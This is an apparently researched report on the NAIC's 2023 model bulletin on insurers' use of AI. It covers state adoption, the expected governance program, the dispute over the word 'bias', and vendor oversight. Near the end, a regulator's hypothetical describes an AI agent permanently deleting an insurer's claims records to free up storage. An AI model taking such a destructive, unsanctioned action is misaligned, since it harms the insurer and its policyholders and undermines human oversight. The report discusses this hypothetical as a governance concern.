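# The NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers

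## What the bulletin is and the insurance law it rests on

The Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers is a template notice that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted on December 4, 2023. A state insurance department can fill in its own name and statutes and send the notice to every insurer it licenses. The department uses the notice to remind insurers that existing insurance law covers decisions they make with AI, explain how it expects them to govern that AI, and list what its examiners may ask to see. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia had issued a version by May 2026.

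### State regulators and the NAIC

In the United States, the states regulate insurance, with little federal involvement. This arrangement dates from the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Under that act, a federal law does not override state insurance law unless the federal law specifically relates to the business of insurance, according to the *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026) from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers. Each state has its own insurance regulator, usually called a commissioner, and an insurer answers to the regulator in every state where it sells insurance.

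The chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories govern the NAIC, and through it they set common standards and review one another's work. It has no direct power over insurers. Much of what it produces is templates, and their force depends on who has to act on them. A model law is a draft statute, which binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. A regulation is a binding rule that a department makes under a power granted by statute. A bulletin is weaker than either, since a department uses it only to tell insurers how it interprets existing law. A commissioner can issue one quickly because it doesn't go through the legislature, but for the same reason it cannot create a duty that the law lacks. The NAIC (2023) press release describes the text as a guiding document, "not a model law or regulation."

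The Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee, which has members from 15 states, wrote the bulletin. It presented a first draft on June 29, 2023, took two rounds of public comment and adopted the text on December 1. The full NAIC membership adopted it on December 4 at a meeting in Orlando. Between drafts, the committee shifted the focus toward outcomes, aligned key definitions with those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and revised the passages on vendor contracts and testing. Kathleen Birrane of Maryland chaired the committee, with Michael Conway of Colorado and Doug Ommen of Iowa as vice-chairs. Conway and Ommen later disagreed about what should follow the bulletin.

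The bulletin has four sections. Section 1 gives the background and legal authority, and Section 2 defines terms. Section 3 gives the guidance, which is mainly that every insurer should keep a written program for governing its AI (the "AIS Program"). Section 4 lists what an insurance department may request in an investigation.

### The five model acts

In Section 1 of the bulletin, the NAIC (2023) bases its expectations of insurers on five of its own model acts and leaves blanks for each state to insert its version.

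The first two govern how insurers treat consumers. The Unfair Trade Practices Model Act (#880) defines and prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in insurance. The Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Model Act (#900) sets standards for investigating and settling claims. Most of the ways an AI system could wrong a policyholder are illegal only if they fall under one of these two acts.

The Property and Casualty Model Rating Law (#1780) adds a rule that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The law lets insurers sort people by risk, but it forbids, for example, charging two customers different rates for the same risk. The bulletin makes the insurer responsible for meeting this standard when machine learning is used to build the rates. The rating law covers only property and casualty lines, such as fire and marine insurance, and the bulletin cites no equivalent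 for life or health insurance.

The other two acts give regulators information. The Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Model Act (#305) requires insurers to report on their governance, and the bulletin applies that requirement to their governance of AI. Section 4 of the bulletin depends on the Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law (#693), which is the basis for market conduct actions. A department takes these actions, which range from market analysis to targeted examinations, to check how an insurer treats consumers.

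### Does existing law reach far enough?

The bulletin rests on the argument that the legal standard applies to an insurer's decision however it was made. Insurers must not violate the trade practices or claims acts "regardless of the methods the Insurer used to determine or support its actions". If an insurer refuses a valid claim in a way the claims act prohibits, it breaks the law whether an adjuster or a neural network made the decision. On this view, legislatures don't need to extend the law to AI, because it already applies regardless of the tool used.

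This seems right for rates and claim denials, and it prevents insurers from excusing a bad decision by blaming the model. But it does not support all of the bulletin's guidelines, which include keeping an inventory of predictive models and notifying consumers that AI is in use. A rule against bad decisions does not by itself require such measures, and neither do any of the five acts, as the bulletin describes them. The governance act comes closest, but it only requires an insurer to report on whatever governance it has. The bulletin argues instead that AI without proper controls can make inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory decisions more likely, so insurers should have controls. That is sensible advice, but it is hard to find a statutory requirement in it.

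Detection is also a problem, because a standard for decisions protects people only if somebody can tell when a decision breaks it. At a September 2025 meeting recorded in the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025), the law professor Peter Kochenburger said that insurance consumers currently get virtually no transparency. The one exception he named was the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a law from the 1970s that covers a limited part of the data insurers now use. Someone overcharged because of a model may have no reason to suspect it. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, said at the same meeting that her state's commissioner already has statutory power to write disclosure rules, but that having a model law to refer to would make it easier. The claim that existing law suffices is therefore probably weakest on disclosure.

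### An outcome that is already illegal

The bulletin's central term is "Adverse Consumer Outcome", which means an insurer's decision, subject to standards the department enforces, that "adversely impacts the consumer in a manner that violates those standards". The decision must both harm the consumer and violate a standard. Suppose a model raises a homeowner's premium by 40% after analyzing an aerial photograph of the roof. The increase leaves the homeowner worse off, but it is not an Adverse Consumer Outcome if the new rate complies with the rating law. It may well be one if the photograph shows the neighbor's roof.

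The definition fits the argument about existing law because it creates no new prohibition and takes its content from each state's own statutes. It also let the drafters avoid, or at least end, a dispute. The final debate before adoption was about bias, according to the headline of InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*, and the adopted text has no formal definition of bias or harm. Hilton (2026), in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, describes that omission as intentional. According to Hilton (2025), in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, consumer advocates were disappointed that the bulletin left out elements of discrimination that the NAIC had included in its 2020 AI principles.

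Because an Adverse Consumer Outcome has to be unlawful, an insurer must settle a legal question before it knows what to look for. Its program should reduce the risk of these outcomes, so an insurer that reads unfair discrimination narrowly can, in good faith, build a narrow program. Insurers are also supposed to scale their controls to the "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers," which means the severity of the adverse economic impact of an Adverse Consumer Outcome. That definition leaves out lawful harm and the non-economic part of unlawful harm. It seems an odd way to measure the harm from a wrongly refused medical treatment.

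Under Section 4, insurers should expect examination questions about the outcomes of their AI systems, "including Adverse Consumer Outcomes". This wording is also awkward because, read literally, it means regulators would be asking insurers to list their own violations.

### How far "expected to" can bind

The bulletin's wording varies in force. Insurers "must" comply with the statutes, and they "are expected to" develop, implement and maintain an AIS Program, which "should" contain certain elements. The department only "encourages" testing for errors and bias. A clause near the end accepts that insurers may demonstrate compliance with the law "through alternative means", including practices that differ from those in the bulletin. The bulletin's stated goal is to make insurers aware of the department's expectations, and it says it does not aim to prescribe specific practices or documents.

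Hilton's 2026 article states that the bulletin "carries no authority". That seems about right for the written program. A department probably could not penalize an insurer just for lacking one if its only ground were a bulletin that permits other means of showing compliance.

Insurers are, however, bound by the statutes behind the bulletin and must submit to examination. An insurer can expect questions about its AI "regardless of the existence or scope of a written AIS Program". The alternative-means clause lets it show in a different way that its decisions were lawful, but it must still show it. An insurer without a program would have to assemble its answers model by model after the examiner asked. For most companies, that is probably a better reason to write things down than the bulletin's use of the word "expected", but only to the extent that insurance departments actually ask.

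### Which states have adopted it, and what they changed

According to the NAIC's adoption map (2026), which is current to May 1, 2026, Alaska was the first state to issue a version of the bulletin, on February 1, 2024. By the end of that year, 20 states and the District of Columbia had issued one. Adoption then slowed, with Delaware, New Jersey and Wisconsin following in early 2025, Hawaii in December 2025, and no state in the first four months of 2026. North Dakota is not on the list, although its representative told the September 2025 meeting that it was working on a version. Florida is also absent, although its commissioner chairs the NAIC committee responsible for AI.

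Four states appear on the map under rules of their own:

| State | Instrument | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Bulletin B-0036-20 | Issued September 30, 2020 |
| California | Bulletin 2022-5 | Issued June 30, 2022 |
| Colorado | Regulation 3 CCR 702-10 | In effect November 13, 2023; amendments in effect October 15, 2025 |
| New York | Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 | Issued July 11, 2024 |

Unlike the others, Colorado's is a binding regulation. It first applied to life insurers that use external consumer data, such as information from outside the insurance application, and it requires them to have a governance and risk management framework. California, Texas, Florida and New York are the four most populous states, so "about half the states" overstates the share of the US population the bulletin covers.

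The map includes a caveat that it does not establish whether a state's version contains every element of the model. Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) repeats most of the NAIC text word for word, with Wisconsin statutes in place of the five model acts. A few of the changes have some substance. The opening reminder is addressed to all entities the office regulates, rather than only to licensed insurers as in the NAIC text, though the written program is still expected only of insurers. Insurers are to guard against "violations of applicable law", which is wider than the unfair trade practices and unfair claims practices named in the NAIC text. The paragraph on rates applies to whatever rates the state's rating chapter governs, instead of only property and casualty rates.

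Connecticut's bulletin of February 26, 2024 largely follows the NAIC's, but the law firm Day Pitney (2024) pointed out that it adds an annual certification, which the model does not require. Having to certify every year makes the matter harder for insurers to treat as optional. The bulletin also replaced a 2022 notice about big data and discrimination, and Day Pitney thought it remained to be seen whether dropping that focus meant a change in enforcement.

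### Whether to replace the bulletin with a model law

The bulletin rests on existing law, and on May 12, 2025, the NAIC's working group on big data and AI asked the public whether that law is good enough. The group spent most of a meeting on August 12 hearing answers, according to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*. It received 33 comment letters, and some respondents thought the NAIC should simply encourage more states to adopt the bulletin.

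When the group met on September 29, 2025, the two former vice-chairs of the drafting committee disagreed. Conway wanted the group to start on a model law or regulation, beginning with consumer disclosures and adding more later. Ommen thought a model law premature, though he added that he didn't mean legal action was unnecessary. He thought regulators needed to know what insurers were doing before they legislated, and that they could learn this from the bulletin and a new questionnaire for examiners (now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement). Kochenburger replied that anyone could make the same argument about AI indefinitely, because the technology keeps changing. That seems a fair objection to waiting in general, but less so to waiting for one pilot with an end date. Colton Schulz of North Dakota asked only for an analysis of what a model law could address that the bulletin doesn't. The meeting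 ended with a plan to survey members about transparency.

Conway, the Colorado commissioner, has since made the case more fully in an August 2026 interview with Ross (2026), in *NAIC summer 2026*. He argued mainly from jurisdiction, saying that if insurance regulators don't act, "somebody else will fill that void". Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2026 that gave its attorney general wide authority over the technology, but the legislature exempted insurance because a 2021 statute had already put insurers' use of AI under the insurance commissioner. Conway said insurers had resisted the 2021 bill but were later "exceptionally happy" to have it, since it spared them a second regulator.

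This argument about who regulates comes from an official with a stake in the answer, and it rests on one state. Still, it identifies something a bulletin may be unable to do. A statute about AI in insurance protected Colorado's insurers from the attorney general, and a state that has only the bulletin has no such statute. State authority has also been under threat from Congress, which in 2025 debated restricting what states could do about AI before dropping the idea, partly at the urging of state regulators. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) covers a field where state and federal protections already coexist and where Congress is considering AI legislation.

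State legislators drafted their own model law, NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The draft of June 17, 2025 covers only claims, across all lines of insurance. It requires a "qualified human professional" to make every decision to deny all or part of a claim, and defines this as someone with authority under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny the claim. Before deciding, that person must analyze the facts and the policy independently of any algorithm, check the accuracy of the algorithm's output, and review any earlier human decision on the claim. AI may not be the sole basis for a denial or adjustment, and the denial letter must state that it wasn't. The insurer must record who decided, when and why. The draft does not prohibit AI from approving a claim without human review.

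The American Medical Association supported the draft, citing health insurers' use of AI to deny coverage with little or no human oversight. Four trade associations representing life, health, mutual and property-casualty insurers objected in a joint letter. They argued that one set of rules could not suit lines of insurance that use AI so differently, that existing technology-neutral laws were sufficient, and that NCOIL should first find out whether those laws failed to cover any specific risk. The second objection is also the bulletin's central argument, but the associations used it to oppose the draft. The third is harder to dismiss, and it is close to what Schulz asked for from the regulators' side.

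The underlying disagreement is about whether the law should judge the decision or the way the insurer reached it. The bulletin treats human involvement as one factor in how strict the controls need to be, while the NCOIL draft requires it for denials, even if the machine is more accurate. According to minutes from the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026), Florida's commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, told the committee in August 2026 about a health insurer whose almost fully automated claims process gave better results than its usual process with people in it. Most people he had discussed this with still preferred substantial human involvement, even if it led to worse outcomes. If they are typical, a standard based only on outcomes leaves out something policyholders care about.

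By late 2026 the NAIC had not adopted an AI model law, and the committee did not consider a proposal for one at its August meeting. The committee's AI work centered on the examination supplement, which 12 states were piloting, and a framework for outside vendors of data and models. It hoped to have both ready for adoption at the Fall National Meeting. On April 19, 2026, NCOIL's executive committee adopted a resolution defending state regulation of AI in insurance. The resolution's sponsor, New York assemblyman Erik Dilan, was also a sponsor of the model act.

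Individual states were already considering further rules of their own. A bill in the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) would write a "tool-neutral" framework for insurers' AI into statute, months after the state's commissioner adopted the bulletin. California's insurance department began surveying insurers about their AI to help it decide whether it needs further safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Answers were due on December 30, and a public workshop was planned for December 15. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on December 4, three years after the NAIC adopted the bulletin, that Connecticut's proposal would also require insurers to have mechanisms for halting unauthorized AI actions.

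## The written program an insurer is expected to keep

Section 3 of the bulletin describes the written program, or AIS Program. The program is meant to reduce the risk of Adverse Consumer Outcomes, which are decisions that harm a consumer and violate insurance law. The NAIC groups its guidelines for the program under four headings: general guidelines (1.0), governance (2.0), risk management and internal controls (3.0), and third-party systems and data (4.0).

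### Scope, responsibility and notice

Under guideline 1.6, the program should cover the use of AI at every stage of the insurance business, from product design and marketing through underwriting and pricing to claims and fraud detection. Under guideline 1.7, it should also cover every stage in the life of an AI system, from design and validation through updates to retirement. The program should cover systems built by vendors as well as those built by the insurer.

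Guideline 1.3 makes senior management responsible for the program and the insurer's AI strategy, and accountable to the board or one of its committees. The July 2023 draft called for the board or a committee to adopt the program. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, objected in a comment letter published by the NAIC (2023). It thought directors should know about the program, but that requiring their approval would slow down changes in a fast-moving area. The October draft dropped the requirement for board approval. This probably makes programs easier to update, but it also removes a vote that would have helped show that directors had read them.

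Under Guideline 1.5, insurers may make the program part of their existing enterprise risk management, the company-wide process for identifying and controlling risks. They may also adopt all or part of an outside standard, such as version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

Under Guideline 1.9, the program should include procedures for telling affected consumers that AI is in use and for giving them "appropriate levels of information" for the stage they are at, such as applying or claiming. The committee added this guideline in October. In the trade groups' letters on the October draft, which the NAIC (2023) published, ACLI accepted the notice but not the access to information. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) asked whether insurers would have to disclose every decision that came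 from an AI system, and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) wanted the guideline deleted. The committee kept it word for word and never answered APCIA's question. An insurer could plausibly read the guideline as calling for little more than a general statement on its website.

### Committees, inventories and checks

The governance guidelines are softly worded, listing only what an insurer "should consider addressing." The main suggestion is one or more committees with members from units such as underwriting, claims, actuarial, data science, compliance and legal. The guidelines also suggest setting out who can make which decisions, how staff escalate problems, and how the insurer trains them.

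Guideline 2.3 also mentions independent decision-makers and "lines of defense". In risk management, the latter usually means that the people who build and use a model check it first, a separate risk or compliance team checks their work, and internal auditors check both. For example, the data scientist who built a pricing model should not be the only person who decides whether it works.

The risk management guidelines cover each stage of a model's life. Someone has to approve the system before the insurer builds or buys it, and set limits on what it may do automatically (3.1). The insurer then needs to know its data, including its lineage, which is the record of where each item came from and what was done to it (3.2). Suppose a pricing model uses an annual mileage figure that a data broker guessed from the customer's zip code. The model is really using the zip code, and the insurer could discover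 this only from the lineage.

Guideline 3.3 calls for an inventory of the insurer's predictive models, with a description of each and detailed records of how the insurer developed and uses it. Guideline 3.4 covers validation. One method is to compare a model's output with expert judgment. Another is to measure the model on data not used in its development, then compare that result with its performance after launch. Repeating this second comparison reveals model drift, the decline in performance that occurs when current data no longer resemble the training data. If a model's repair estimates were off by 5% on average in development and are off by 12% this quarter, the insurer should find out why.

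The bulletin covers record retention in one line (3.6) and sets no retention period. An insurer has to choose one, presumably long enough to respond to a late complaint or an examination.

APCIA complained that documenting every model in this way, including models insurers had used for years under existing regulation, would be "a substantial project for any company". It asked for a transition period of at least six months to a year and a safe harbor for good-faith efforts. The adopted text has neither, although it lets insurers show compliance with the law by other means.

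### Matching the controls to the risk

An insurer does not have to treat every system alike. Its controls should match its own assessment of the risk to consumers, based on five factors:

- the nature of the decision that the system makes or supports
- the type and degree of potential harm to consumers
- how far humans take part in the final decision
- how transparent and explainable the outcome is to the consumer
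- how much the insurer relies on data, models and systems from third parties

The bulletin gives no scale or weights for these factors, although guideline 1.4 singles out the degree of harm. That harm is measured for "a consumer", so an error that costs 50,000 people $200 each would seem to count as a $200 harm. The insurer should also consider the risk of Adverse Consumer Outcomes, which may let it count how often an error happens.

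The Center for Economic Justice (CEJ), a consumer advocacy group, objected to insurers rating their own systems. It argued in a September 2023 letter that regulators should treat every consumer-facing system, including chatbots, as high risk, because any of them could deprive someone of essential coverage or a fair claim payment. A chatbot, for example, can mislead a customer into losing a benefit. Insurers have a reason to rate themselves leniently, but rating every consumer-facing system as high risk would not help them decide which of those systems to check most closely.

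### A hypothetical auto insurer

Suppose an auto insurer has two AI systems. One estimates repair costs from a customer's photographs and sends a claim offer that no employee reviews. The other summarizes police reports, medical records and invoices for the adjusters who decide injury claims. In testimony to the New York State Assembly, the NAIC listed damage assessment and document summarization among the current uses of AI in claims. The ratings below are illustrative, and "high" means more risk.

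| Factor | Photo system | Summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the decision | High: sets the claim offer | Medium: informs the adjuster's decision |
| Potential harm | High: could underpay by thousands of dollars | Medium: could omit an injury or an invoice |
| Human involvement | High: nobody reviews the offer | Low: an adjuster decides, with the originals at hand |
| Explainability | High: the customer sees only a figure | Low: the adjuster can give reasons from the file |
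| Third parties | Medium: the insurer's own model, trained partly on purchased repair prices | High: another company's language model |

The photo system needs strict controls. Before launch, the insurer should compare its offers with experienced adjusters' estimates for the same cars. It should limit the automation, for example by sending claims above $3,000 or with unclear photographs to a person. After launch, it can compare offers with repair shops' final bills every month to detect drift, such as offers becoming too low because newer cars have costly sensors in their bumpers. It would also be wise to check whether offers fall short more often for some groups of customers. Customers should learn that software produced the offer, see the parts and labor behind it, and have a way to reach an adjuster. For each claim, the insurer should keep the photographs, the offer and the model version.

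Lighter controls are enough for the summary tool. The insurer can list it in the inventory, train staff in its limits, and compare a sample of summaries with the originals each month. The tool's high rating for third parties also calls for protecting the medical records sent to the outside company and repeating the sample check whenever that company changes its model.

The tool's lower rating depends on adjusters opening the originals. If they are too busy and decide from the summary alone, human review is only nominal and the tool needs stricter controls. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specializes in insurers, used a similar example when he spoke to the NAIC's big data and AI working group on August 13, 2026. According to the NAIC minutes, he asked whether the reviewer of a claim summary has enough information, time and authority to question it.

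### How testing for bias stayed optional

Under the guidelines, an insurer should validate that a model works. Testing whether its results are biased or unfairly discriminatory is something the department only "encourages". The NAIC's markup of the July draft shows how the committee revised this and other passages in October:

| | July 2023 draft | October 2023 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
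| Written program | Encouraged | Expected | Expected |
| Board of directors | Should adopt the program | Holds senior management accountable | Same as October |
| Notice to consumers | Absent | Included | Included |
| Testing for bias | Encouraged "where possible" | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Caveat about demographic data | Included | Absent | Absent |
| The word "bias" | Defined | Defined | Undefined, but still in use |

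According to the July draft, insurers and regulators lacked reliable demographic data, which made it hard to test directly whether a system's decisions were lawful. Regulators therefore also had to rely on governance, so they encouraged insurers to keep a written program. In October the committee dropped this reasoning and upgraded the program from encouraged to expected, but it did not change the status of testing.

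CEJ wanted to reverse the order, so that insurers would test outcomes first and build their governance around the results. It accepted that governance makes sense for insolvencies and data breaches, which are too rare to reveal much about how well a company manages the risk. AI systems in insurance, by contrast, produce billions of consumer outcomes a year, and these are similar across companies: whether an application led to a policy, at what premium, and whether the insurer paid a claim and how much. CEJ also pointed to more than 40 years of testing for discrimination under federal laws on credit, employment and insurance. It argued that regulators lack the staff to examine every insurer's own approach, but could compare companies quickly using common metrics.

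CEJ attached its own draft bulletin, with a required test. A simple model predicts an outcome y, such as a claim cost, from several facts about the customer:

y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + e

Each X is a fact, each b shows how much that fact contributes, and e is whatever the model fails to explain. The insurer then adds a protected characteristic, such as race, as a control variable C₁:

y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + b₄C₁ + e

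If a fact loses at least 75% of its predictive power after this step, it was mostly a proxy for race, and the insurer may not use it. For example, if the coefficient on a customer's occupation falls from 0.40 to 0.08, a loss of 80%, the insurer may not use occupation. If it falls only to 0.30, a loss of 25%, the insurer may still use it. If the protected characteristic itself explains 75% or more of the outcome, the insurer may not use the system at all.

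Disparate impact occurs when a factor genuinely predicts cost but still affects one group more than others. CEJ would not treat this as a violation, but would require the insurer to look for alternatives and accept any change that cut the disparity by at least 80% while losing no more than 10% of the model's predictive power. These thresholds are policy choices rather than statistical facts. The test for individual factors is easiest to apply to models with a clear coefficient for each factor, which a neural network that analyzes photographs does not have.

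NAMIC replied that the laws behind the bulletin do not provide for testing outcomes. It argued that under those laws, fairness depends on what goes into a rate, and an outcome is bad when the rate diverges from the risk. If insurers had to charge all groups similar amounts, it warned, premiums would rise for everyone. It added that property and casualty insurers generally do not collect data on protected characteristics and do not want to. CEJ proposed inferring race from names and addresses with the BIFSG method. NAMIC called this inherently flawed, partly because it does not account for people of more than one race, and doubted that anyone could estimate religion or sexual orientation with confidence. APCIA said the data were no better in October than in July, and asked the committee to restore the caveat and delete the encouragement to test.

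The legal objection seems right about disparate impact, and a bulletin could not have made testing mandatory without a basis in statute. The objection is weaker against testing for proxies. NAMIC itself said that a rating factor that doesn't predict risk is already unlawful. A factor that appears to predict risk only because it tracks race seems to fall under the same rule, and an insurer can hardly identify such a factor without some kind of test.

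### The dispute over one word

Both camps disliked the word "bias", for different reasons. The drafts defined it, in effect, as treating some people, groups or attributes better or worse than others. That definition covers ordinary insurance pricing, in which a driver with three accidents pays more than a driver with none. According to NAIC minutes, NAMIC argued at the committee's November 16, 2023 meeting that mitigating bias in this sense would leave insurers unable to classify customers by risk. ACLI and America's Health Insurance Plans, a trade group, preferred "unfair discrimination", which insurance law already defines. CEJ had asked in September why the familiar term wasn't enough.

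By the December 1 meeting, the definition of "bias" was being dropped, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) called the most notable revision. But the word remained in five places, once in the sentence on testing and four times in the phrase "bias analysis and minimization". Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC said this still set a standard "not tethered to the bulletin's governing laws", InsuranceNewsNet reported. Birny Birnbaum, CEJ's executive director, suggested replacing it with "unfair discrimination" in all five places, which made regulators uncomfortable. Doug Ommen of Iowa leaned toward deleting the word because "we don't really have agreement on what it is", and doubted that regulators were ready to identify some of the unintentional effects. The committee advanced the text with the word still in it, and Iowa abstained.

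AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* (2023) reports that the full membership approved the bulletin three days later, while trade groups maintained that the word "bias" did not meet the industry's legal standard. Insurers therefore have to analyze and minimize bias without a definition of it in the bulletin. One company may take the word to mean statistical error and another unequal results by race, and both could say they followed the guideline.

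### What insurers report about their own practice

The NAIC published surveys of auto insurers in December 2022, home insurers in August 2023, life insurers in December 2023 and health insurers in May 2025. *NAIC survey* (Hilton, 2023) reported that 88% of the auto insurers used AI or machine learning, planned to, or planned to explore it. Among life insurers, 58% used it or were interested, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*. Only 41% of life insurers went beyond the Fair Credit Reporting Act's requirements in telling policyholders how their data was used in underwriting and pricing, and 37% did so for marketing.

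The health survey covered 93 companies in 16 states and found that 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, according to the *2025 NAIC Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. That figure isn't directly comparable with the auto result. The health survey counted generalized linear models, a long-established statistical method, but the auto and home surveys did not, according to the NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025).

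The NAIC reported that nearly 92% of the health insurers had governance principles modeled on its own AI principles. Some 80% to 82% documented the accuracy and reliability of their models' results, and 70% to 76% tested for drift and bias, according to Mondaq's *US NAIC Spring 2025 National Meeting Highlights* (2025).

Insurers reported these figures themselves, and having principles is easier than having a working program. The testing figure combines drift and bias, so it doesn't show how many insurers compare results across racial or other protected groups. Still, if around seven in ten health insurers already do some testing of this kind, the industry's practical objections to it look weaker, at least for health insurance.

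### Do the guidelines fit generative and agentic AI?

The bulletin defines an AI System broadly enough to include systems that write text or act with some autonomy, but its detailed guidelines are narrower. The inventory (3.3), the description of a model's goals (3.7) and the procedures for detecting errors (2.4) all refer specifically to Predictive Models, which find patterns in historic data. The bulletin defines Generative AI but otherwise mentions it only in a note that testing should suit the type of system.

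In an August 2026 presentation, Imsirovic distinguished three kinds of AI. Predictive AI scores or classifies. Generative AI produces content and can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI works through a series of steps and can update records or move a task forward. He said each creates a different governance problem, and that a company should add new controls on top of the earlier ones. For generative AI, he wanted records of the prompts, and new tests whenever a vendor updates the model. For agentic AI, he wanted tested permissions, a log of actions, a way to stop the system and return to a safe state, and a person with authority to override it.

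The proportionality rule is largely sound. Imsirovic named five factors: the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, whether the company can explain the result, how quickly the system can change, and dependence on third parties. He called his approach consistent with the bulletin, and most of his factors match it closely. Only speed of change has no counterpart there. The bulletin covers drift, which is usually gradual, but a vendor's update can change a system suddenly.

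The bulletin also leaves out reversibility. At the same meeting, Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, compared a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information, which an employee can correct, with an agent that permanently deletes the insurer's claims records to free up storage. The bulletin measures harm only by the economic impact on a consumer, so it would capture the second failure poorly.

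The larger difficulty is that the guidelines treat the model as the thing to list and approve. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models did 59% better on simulated cyberattacks with ten times the computing budget and no retraining. More tools or wider permissions can have a similar effect. If the hypothetical insurer let its summary tool pay invoices as well as read them, the model and perhaps its inventory entry would stay the same, but the risk would be much greater. Guideline 3.1, on limits to automation, applies to such a change but has no detail on permissions, logs or shutdown. Regulators have started to address this in an August 2026 draft of their questionnaire for examiners, which defines agentic AI and asks how insurers assess autonomy and reversibility.

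There may still be time to revise the guidelines. Imsirovic said that agentic AI in insurance was mostly in early pilots and lower-stakes roles, partly because companies were cautious about regulation. When he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop. Ommen asked whether written procedures were beginning to appear, and Imsirovic replied that he had not seen much documentation and had learned most of what he knew from conversations. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such documentation, so his answer is weak evidence about how many insurers have a written program.

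## Overseeing vendors of AI systems and data

Insurers often buy models and data from other companies. A home insurer might buy roof-condition scores from a firm that analyzes aerial photographs, and an auto insurer might use another company's language model to summarize its claim files. Insurance departments license the insurers but mostly not the vendors. A department that wants to know how a purchased model works therefore has to start with the insurer, which may not know. According to NAIC minutes, the Pennsylvania regulator Michael McKenney told a working group in August 2026 that his state has 7,000 property and casualty rate filings, and that insurers do not have access to the vendors' data sets and model details.

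The insurer keeps its legal duty when it buys AI systems or data from a vendor. If a purchased score makes a rate unfairly discriminatory, the insurer has broken the rating law, just as it would have with its own model. Under Guideline 4.0 of the bulletin, the insurer should use its position as a customer to find out enough before it buys, get certain rights into the contract, and then exercise them.

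### Guideline 4.0 step by step

The guideline applies to AI systems developed by third parties and to third-party data used to develop AI systems. The NAIC defines a third party as any organization other than the insurer that supplies AI-related services, data or other resources. ACLI, the life insurers' trade association, wanted to exclude insurers' affiliates from this definition, but the committee did not, so a sister company that builds a model for the insurer counts as a third party.

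Item 4.1 covers due diligence. The insurer should have a way to assess the vendor and its product to ensure that the resulting decisions "will meet the legal standards imposed on the Insurer itself". For the roof score, the insurer would want to know how old the photographs are, how often the score matches an inspector's findings, and whether the vendor used any neighborhood data that could stand in for race. Good average accuracy nationwide would not be enough, since the houses it insures may be older or have different roofs.

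Item 4.2 covers two contract terms, to be included "where appropriate and available". One gives the insurer a right to audit the vendor, to receive reports from qualified auditors, or both. The other requires the vendor to cooperate with the insurer when a regulator investigates how the insurer uses the product. Audit reports are probably more practical, because one auditor can examine the vendor for all its customers and the vendor does not have to open its model to each of them. But the bulletin does not define who is qualified or what they should check, so a report on data security alone might be enough.

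Under item 4.3, the insurer should use those rights to confirm that the vendor complies with the contract and any rules that apply to it. The guideline sets no frequency for these checks. Since controls should match the risk, an insurer would presumably audit a vendor whose score affects premiums more often than one whose software sorts the mail.

These provisions are loosely worded. The insurer's process "may include, as appropriate," the three items, and the item on contract terms is qualified further. An insurer that asked for audit rights and was refused seems to have satisfied 4.2.

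### How the committee softened the vendor terms

The July 2023 draft went further, as the NAIC markup of it shows. It listed four contract terms, without the words "where appropriate and available":

- The vendor keeps an AIS Program of its own, to the standard expected of the insurer.
- The insurer may audit the vendor for compliance.
- The insurer receives reports from qualified auditors confirming that compliance.
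- The vendor cooperates with regulators who investigate or examine the insurer.

ACLI objected in its September 2023 letter that many vendors do not specialize in insurance and hold no insurance license, so they might refuse terms that put them under the "oversight" of state insurance regulators. It argued that this would leave insurers of every size with fewer vendors to choose from. ACLI wanted to keep only a commitment to cooperate with regulatory inquiries.

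In October, the committee removed the provision for a vendor's own AIS Program, let audit reports substitute for audit rights, and added the qualification about availability. It also stopped asking insurers to assess a vendor's AI governance as part of due diligence. Under the adopted text, the vendor has a duty to cooperate with the insurer but no longer has a separate duty to cooperate with the insurer's regulators. Item 4.3 also changed after October. It had referred to performing audits and now refers to performing "contractual rights regarding audits", so an insurer that never obtained such rights arguably has no audits to perform.

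One revision made the guideline stricter. Under the July version, insurers had to check that a vendor's system was "designed to" meet the legal standards. Since October, they have had to consider whether the decisions themselves will meet those standards, which is harder to show. The committee added this requirement while reducing the information an insurer could expect from the vendor.

New York's 2024 circular letter has much the same two contract terms and the same qualification, according to Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Final Circular Letter Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance*. If enough states ask for the same terms, vendors that sell mainly to insurers may start to offer them as standard, but a language model company with few insurance customers has less reason to do so.

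### When a vendor refuses

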